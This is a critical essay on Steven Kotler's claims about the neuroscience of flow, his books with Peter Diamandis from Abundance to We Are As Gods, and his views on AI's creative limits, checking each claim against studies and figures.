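Kotler told Fresh Consulting that flow is now "completely neurobiological, completely measurable, and very, very, very trainable". But in Drexel University's *Your Brain in the Zone*, about a 2024 brain-imaging study of creative flow, the psychologist John Kounios says researchers have not agreed on what flow is. Some think of it as intense concentration that shuts out everything else. Others link creative flow to the default-mode network, a group of brain areas active when the mind wanders.

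Kotler's model depends on concentration, but de Sampaio Barros et al. (2024) interpret flow in extreme sports as a broad, open kind of attention instead of a narrow focus on the task. They recorded the brain activity of people balancing on a slackline. This is only one study, but it concerns the kind of athlete on whom Kotler based his theory.

Experiments on flow may be measuring different things under the same name. Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states*, point out that Csikszentmihalyi discovered flow in experts doing things they loved, while laboratory volunteers often do unfamiliar tasks under tight restrictions. Physical measurements are also inconsistent. As a task gets harder, the stress hormone cortisol rises in some studies, falls in others, and in others peaks at moderate difficulty or shows no pattern. Durcan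 and colleagues offer a 24-item checklist to make future experiments easier to compare.

Comparing flow with boredom or frustration is also a problem, because bored or frustrated people may stop trying, and a difference in their brain activity could come from effort alone. Joessel, Pichon and Bavelier (2023), in *A video-game-based method to induce states of high and low flow*, say it is unclear whether earlier results reflect flow or just how much people were on task. This is a serious objection to Kotler's slogan that flow follows focus, because many of the benefits he credits to flow might come from the focus.

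Flow is also hard to time. Researchers usually ask about it in a questionnaire afterwards, which gives one answer for the whole experience and can't show when flow began or ended. *Tracking Flow in Real Time* (2026) introduces a way for people playing a virtual-reality game to report their flow continuously. This may make brain recordings much more informative, but it still relies on people saying how they feel. The need for such a method suggests that researchers can't yet read flow directly from the brain.

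*Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, a paper from January 2026, describes a brain-imaging study of people playing a video game. When the game's difficulty matched the players' ability, brain areas involved in control were more strongly connected to areas involved in reward. So researchers can now measure things that tend to accompany flow, but they don't yet have a test that can reliably tell from one person's brain whether that person is in it.

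Kotler's papers are closer to this view than to his interviews. The 2022 review describes the biology of flow as something researchers have started to work out, and *Strange attractors* proposes signals for others to test. His best defence is probably that an interview is no place for a long list of qualifications. That is fair up to a point, but he could say "partly measurable" without taking any longer.

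The evidence on training is also at an early stage. In *Psychological Flow Training* (2023), Norsworthy, Dimmock and colleagues were still testing whether an educational programme on flow was feasible and looking for preliminary signs that it worked. It is therefore premature to call flow "very, very, very trainable", although parts of Kotler's routine, such as turning off a phone, are easy to learn.

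The stakes are higher when Steven Kotler talks about illness. On his research page, he also says that flow "restores network flexibility in the brain" and that this has led to new pathways to recovery. To support that, he would need trials comparing patients who had flow training with similar patients who spent the same time on something else enjoyable, and he cites none there. The Collective's decision to investigate flow as a treatment is still reasonable, and absorbing activities may well help some people with depression.

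## How did he come to write with Peter Diamandis, and who contributes what?

Peter Diamandis is an American entrepreneur with a master's in aerospace engineering from MIT and a medical degree from Harvard, though he has never practised as a doctor. In 1994 he read Charles Lindbergh's account of winning a $25,000 prize for the first nonstop flight from New York to Paris, and decided that a prize could also encourage private spaceflight. According to CBS News, he announced the $10 million X Prize in May 1996 and then struggled for years to raise the money. Burt Rutan's SpaceShipOne won the prize on 4 October 2004. The foundation that ran it, now called XPRIZE, later held competitions for efficient cars and for cleaning up oil spills. In 2008 Diamandis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies.

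### How the partnership began

How and when Kotler met Diamandis is unconfirmed. Kotler told the story in his February 2012 interview with Danaylov, but the interview notes only list it as a topic. *Abundantly Clear*, a 2013 profile of Diamandis in Success, reports only that he "partnered with science writer Steven Kotler". They may have met through Kotler's reporting, since he was writing about science for national magazines while Diamandis was looking for sponsors and could use the publicity, but this is a guess.

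The central idea of their first book, *Abundance*, was probably Diamandis's, since he made the same case for his foundation. In MIT Technology Review's *The Impresario Who Sells Prizes*, he says that his prizes are about "creating a world of abundance", with a "life of possibility" for seven billion people instead of a life of luxury. When the book came out, Kotler told Kirkus Reviews that he and Diamandis weren't promising Rolls-Royces and that people whose basic needs were met could "live a life of possibility". Diamandis told LA Weekly that he wrote the book so that people would understand that "the forces that have made the world better are accelerating".

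### *Abundance* (2012)

Diamandis and Kotler argue that four forces could give everyone clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing, education, health care and energy within a generation. The first is exponential technology. The second is the do-it-yourself innovator, who can now do with a small team what once took a government or a large company. The third is the technology philanthropist, such as Bill Gates, who made a fortune young and spends it on global problems. The fourth is the "rising billion", the world's poorest people, who were about to come online and bring new ideas.

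Kotler thinks people find this hard to believe because of how the brain evolved. In ProSocial World's interview *The Evolution of Abundance* (2012), he said our ancestors lived in a "local and linear" world, where thirty steps took them thirty steps away. Doubling a single step thirty times would take them around the Earth 26 times.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to things that keep doubling. In the same interview, Kotler said that over the past century telecommunications had become 1,000 times cheaper and food 13 times cheaper. That means the price of telecommunications halved about ten times, and the price of food fewer than four. The biggest weakness in the book's case is that the things people need most have improved much more slowly than the technology its argument rests on.

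Kotler's forecasts from 2012 have had mixed results. He told Kirkus that three billion more people would come online within five to ten years. By the authors' later figures, the number of people online rose from 2.4 billion in 2012 to over 5.5 billion in 2025, so he was about right, if perhaps a little early. He also said that the inventor Dean Kamen's water purifier, the Slingshot, would make "a huge dent in water scarcity in just a few years", but it didn't. He was certain that within ten years a handheld device would diagnose anyone, anywhere, better than a board-certified specialist. No such device was in general use by 2022.

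He was also sometimes imprecise with figures. He told Kirkus that a $200 phone matched an $8 billion computer from the 1970s, and told ProSocial World that it beat a $60 million one. The $8 billion may be a slip for $8 million.

### Ten technologies, then and now

In *We Are As Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) write that in their first book, in 2012, they examined ten technologies (counting augmented and virtual reality separately): computers, sensors, networks, artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, 3D printing, augmented and virtual reality, biotechnology and blockchain, the shared digital record-keeping system behind Bitcoin.

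Descriptions from the time differ from the 2026 list. Kotler listed computing, biotechnology, AI, robotics, bioinformatics and 3D printing for Kirkus, and added nanotechnology and synthetic biology for ProSocial World. A critical review from 2014 also mentions nanotechnology, which is missing from the 2026 list. None of these three sources mentions blockchain or virtual reality.

These were examples, and Kotler said there were many more, so they can't prove that the first book left blockchain out. But few people outside computing were talking about blockchain in 2012, and it seems likely that Kotler and Diamandis have attributed a later list to their first book. They present *Abundance* as a prophecy that came true, so a fair test has to use the technologies they actually picked. Blockchain is also an odd entry on a list of technologies that would soon meet everyone's basic needs, since Kotler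 now cites Bitcoin as an example of hype.

### How critics received it

Kotler told Fresh Consulting that the book became a runaway hit, though not at first, and that the *Wall Street Journal* was so offended that it ran "a two-page op-ed naysaying it". He didn't give the op-ed's author, title or date.

There is better evidence that the paper praised the book. The publisher's description, reproduced in UK Fundraising's *Abundance*, quotes the *Journal* as calling it a "manifesto for the future that is grounded in practical solutions". The line probably comes from science writer Michael Shermer's review. The paper could also have run a critical opinion piece, so Kotler may be remembering a real article. But his story leaves out the praise and makes him and Diamandis sound more embattled than they were. When *Abundance* was still a recent book, LA Weekly called it a bestseller and reported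 that Richard Branson and Elon Musk had supplied quotes for it.

The environmental writer Chet Bowers makes a much more basic criticism in *Review of Abundance* (2014), objecting to the idea of universal "human needs" because cultures meet their needs in different ways. Diamandis and Kotler were excited about a phone-sized laboratory that would test people's blood and share the results online. Bowers replies that it would force many communities to change how they understand illness and healing. He also argues that digital technology erodes the "cultural commons", the skills and knowledge that people pass on face to face without paying for them, such as growing food or practising a craft.

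Bowers goes too far when he treats need as a matter of culture, since everyone needs clean water. He is more convincing about solutions, because an outside inventor can easily design something that works well but that nobody in a particular village wants or can repair.

His best point is that *Abundance* gives too little space to the dangers of technology. It leaves them to an afterword, with two and a half pages on cybercrime and about four each on bioterrorism and on robots taking jobs, and then concludes that "putting the brakes on technology just won't work". Kotler told ProSocial World that the book was in no way techno-utopian, but about ten pages at the back do little to support that claim.

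### *Bold* and *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*

*Bold* (2015) turns the argument into advice for entrepreneurs, as its subtitle, *How to Go Big, Create Wealth, and Impact the World*, suggests. Kotler told Kirkus in 2012 that the biggest problems were also the biggest business opportunities, and Diamandis told Success in 2013 that an entrepreneur could "save the world and become a billionaire in the process". This is sometimes true, but a business needs customers who can pay, and the people with the worst problems often can't. *Bold* also includes Kotler's advice on flow, so the series had combined his two subjects well before 2026.

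*The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) is about convergence, the idea that technologies advance even faster when they combine. According to Success' *What Drives Peter Diamandis* (2020), it forecasts changes in transport, health care, education, entertainment, finance and insurance. Convergence is a useful idea because many inventions aren't possible until several others exist. But a product that combines fast-moving technologies can still develop slowly. A medical implant, for instance, also needs surgeons, clinical trials and a regulator's approval, which don't advance as quickly as the technologies.

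### *We Are As Gods* (2026)

The fourth book came out in April 2026. Its title comes from Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who wrote in 1968 that "we are as gods and we might as well get good at it". Diamandis and Kotler count 83 miracles in the Old Testament, sort them into ten types and match each type with modern technologies. Their leading example is the retinal implant that Kotler says "cures" macular degeneration.

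The book gives details that his interview lacked. In a European trial, the average vision of 32 people improved impressively, from about 20/450, which counts as legally blind in America, to 20/160, which does not. The book's projection of the disease's scale is also more sensible, at only about three million people blinded by 2040.

The first book used Kotler's brain science to explain why readers doubted the good news, while this one treats the brain as the main problem to solve. Kotler and Diamandis argue that the brain releases stress hormones when its predictions are wrong. Fast technological change makes them wrong more often, so people feel anxious even as their lives improve. The last third of the book is a "survival guide" to thinking differently.

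In Kotler and Diamandis's *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of the book, Kotler describes "exponential leadership syndrome", in which too much information overloads the brain and breaks up attention. Decisions then become tiring, work loses its meaning and people burn out. His remedies include curiosity, better ways of checking what is true, creativity and collaboration.

Each step is plausible on its own, and the first two will be familiar to most people who use email. But the syndrome isn't a recognised diagnosis. Kotler seems to base the whole sequence on what he has seen in executives and people he knows, and he cites no study that followed people through it.

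His evidence for the overload is also poor. He told Fresh Consulting that humanity produced 181 zettabytes of data in 2025, which he compared to "a quadrillion trillion books", and that it was all "coming into all of our brains". Nobody takes in more than a tiny fraction of the world's data, much of which is copies, recordings and machine logs. At his own rate of 4,000 books to a gigabyte, the total would be about 700 quadrillion books, so his figure was more than a billion times too high.

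The book's cultural evidence isn't much better. The authors count superhero films and shows, which rose from a couple in the decade after 1968 to sixty films and thirty series between 2000 and 2010. They suggest that people turned to myths because technology was changing too fast to understand. A simpler explanation is that computer effects made these films easier to produce and they made a lot of money.

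At the end, they turn to Universe 25, an experiment that John Calhoun began in 1968. He gave mice plenty of food and water and kept predators out, and their society collapsed. Kotler takes this as a sign that mammals are "not hardwired for abundance". But Calhoun himself attributed the collapse largely to crowding. The mice couldn't leave, and eventually there were too many of them for the social roles available. A country can easily have abundance without crowding, or crowding without abundance.

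Kotler also overstates the good news. He says extreme poverty has fallen by 200 million people since 2010 and calls this the largest fall in history in the shortest time. By the World Bank's estimates, it fell by more than a billion between 1990 and 2015, which is about three times as fast. According to the summary, over seven billion people own a smartphone but only about 5.5 billion are online. The first figure probably counts phone subscriptions, and many people have more than one.

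He then prices everything in a modern phone at what it would have cost in the 1980s and concludes that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires. Phones are far more useful than income figures suggest, but nobody can sell a phone's camera and maps for millions of dollars or use them to pay for an operation.

The new book gives the dangers more serious attention. One of its nine chapters is "The Dark Side of Abundance," and an appendix has thirty pages of charts on things getting better, followed by ten on things getting worse. Bowers's complaint about proportion therefore applies much less to this book than to the first.

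Kirkus Reviews found *We Are As Gods* lively and worthwhile, but warned that sceptical readers might object to its relaxed treatment of data collection and the "conspicuously absent question of who will control these technologies". That omission is serious. The book lists facial recognition and predictive policing among its miracles, as ways to prevent crime, but whether they are welcome depends almost entirely on who runs them. Control also matters for the wealth that AI creates. If a few companies own the systems, many people could go without even when there is plenty for everyone.

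The gap is more obvious in the book's opening pages, which quote nine technology leaders on the coming abundance, including Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Kotler told Fresh Consulting that everybody talking loudly about AI "is selling you AI", a warning that also applies to the leaders quoted in his own book.

### The realist and the optimist

Kotler describes himself as "the journalist, the scientist" and "the realist" of the pair, and Diamandis as "the hardcore optimist". He says they meet in the middle. They disagree about AI, longevity and population, and he says the new book sets out both views and lets readers choose between them.

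By Kotler's account, each man also brought a different problem to *We Are As Gods*. Diamandis had kept updating the charts from *Abundance* and was frustrated that people were so gloomy when the numbers looked good. Kotler had noticed that the harms of abundance, such as carbon emissions, call for cooperation on a huge scale, and he wanted to know whether people could learn it. He also seems to have written much of the text. He says he cut the list of miracles from twelve and a half pages to six to spare "my readers", and that he made up the jobs that bringing back extinct species might create.

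Diamandis also brings his contacts. Kamen, whose water purifier Kotler praised in 2012, was involved with both XPRIZE and Singularity University. Such contacts give the pair access to inventors whom most writers would struggle to reach, but also mean that some of the people in the books are the authors' associates.

This division of labour is believable, though Kotler is the only source for most of it. Kotler shares the copyright in the 2026 book with Diamandis's company, PHD Ventures, which fits a real partnership but doesn't show who wrote what.

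The label "realist" fits Kotler better now than it did in 2012, when his promises about water and medicine were as bold as Diamandis's. Today he says that longevity is "a little overhyped", and he mocks a prediction, which he attributes to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that AI will cure all diseases within ten years. He lists this among his disagreements with Diamandis. They also differ on population, but he doesn't explain how. The topics of his April 2026 interview in Danaylov's *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* include what he now regrets about *Abundance*, so he seems to have changed his mind about some of it.

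### Kotler on AI

Kotler uses AI in his research, writing and businesses, and calls it amazing. He also told Fresh Consulting that it is the most overhyped technology since "maybe NFTs and Bitcoin". He thinks it is excellent at narrow tasks, but that companies exaggerate its other abilities to sell products. He expects jobs to disappear slowly, because a job involves laws, habits and relationships as well as tasks.

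The date of that interview matters because AI has moved so quickly. Kotler calls 2025 "this year" and says AI had eliminated 54,000 jobs that year, close to the total the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had reported by early December. The host talks about buying the new book that afternoon, which might suggest April 2026 or later, but he could have meant preordering it. The interview therefore most likely took place in December 2025 or soon after.

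He is right that sellers exaggerate and that jobs change more slowly than technology. His claims about what AI can't do are much weaker. He says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "convergence engines" that are "never really going to do divergent thought", meaning that they can't come up with unusual ideas. He argues that they learn patterns, so they will always drift towards the obvious one. He also says they can't help a scientist at the edge of a field, because their knowledge is limited to what people already know.

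In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for eighty years, so the model could not have found the answer by repeating what people already knew.

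Kotler could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a proof is either right or wrong and a machine can discard its bad ideas. That may explain why AI has done so well in mathematics, and his low opinion of its prose could still be right, but it doesn't justify the word "never".

His own account of the brain also counts against his view. *We Are As Gods* describes the brain as a prediction engine that, "like AI", works by recognising patterns, and Kotler says human creativity comes from combining new information with old ideas. If people can be original that way, learning from patterns can't be what stops a machine from being original.

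Kotler also says that AI writing is "laughable" and won't get better. He is an experienced writer, and his complaint that ChatGPT confidently suggests dull sentences is fair. But his prediction that it won't improve is strange, because he has co-written four books about technologies that keep getting better.

He thinks that people who let AI think for them become worse at thinking, and says it erodes human abilities in twelve or thirteen ways. He cites a study by a friend's team in which a couple of hundred executives let AI write all their emails for a month. By the end, he says, they could no longer write an email themselves, and their grammar and spelling had got worse.

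Kotler doesn't name the study, and the result is hard to believe as he tells it, because adults don't usually forget how to write in a month. The executives may have become slower or lazier, which would be a real but much smaller problem. He also mentions that when he recently had to use a paper map after years of GPS, it took him a while to get used to it again. That sounds like a rusty skill, which is easier to fix than a lost one. The risk may be greater for students, who could come to rely on AI before they have learned to write.

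Kotler mainly advises people to write the first draft themselves and then ask AI for feedback. He argues that if AI writes the first draft, it sets the direction and they never get to develop their own ideas. He also tells people not to use AI to remove all the difficulty from a task, because learning requires some struggle. This advice is sensible even if AI turns out to be far more creative than he expects, since people who want to stay good at writing still have to practise.
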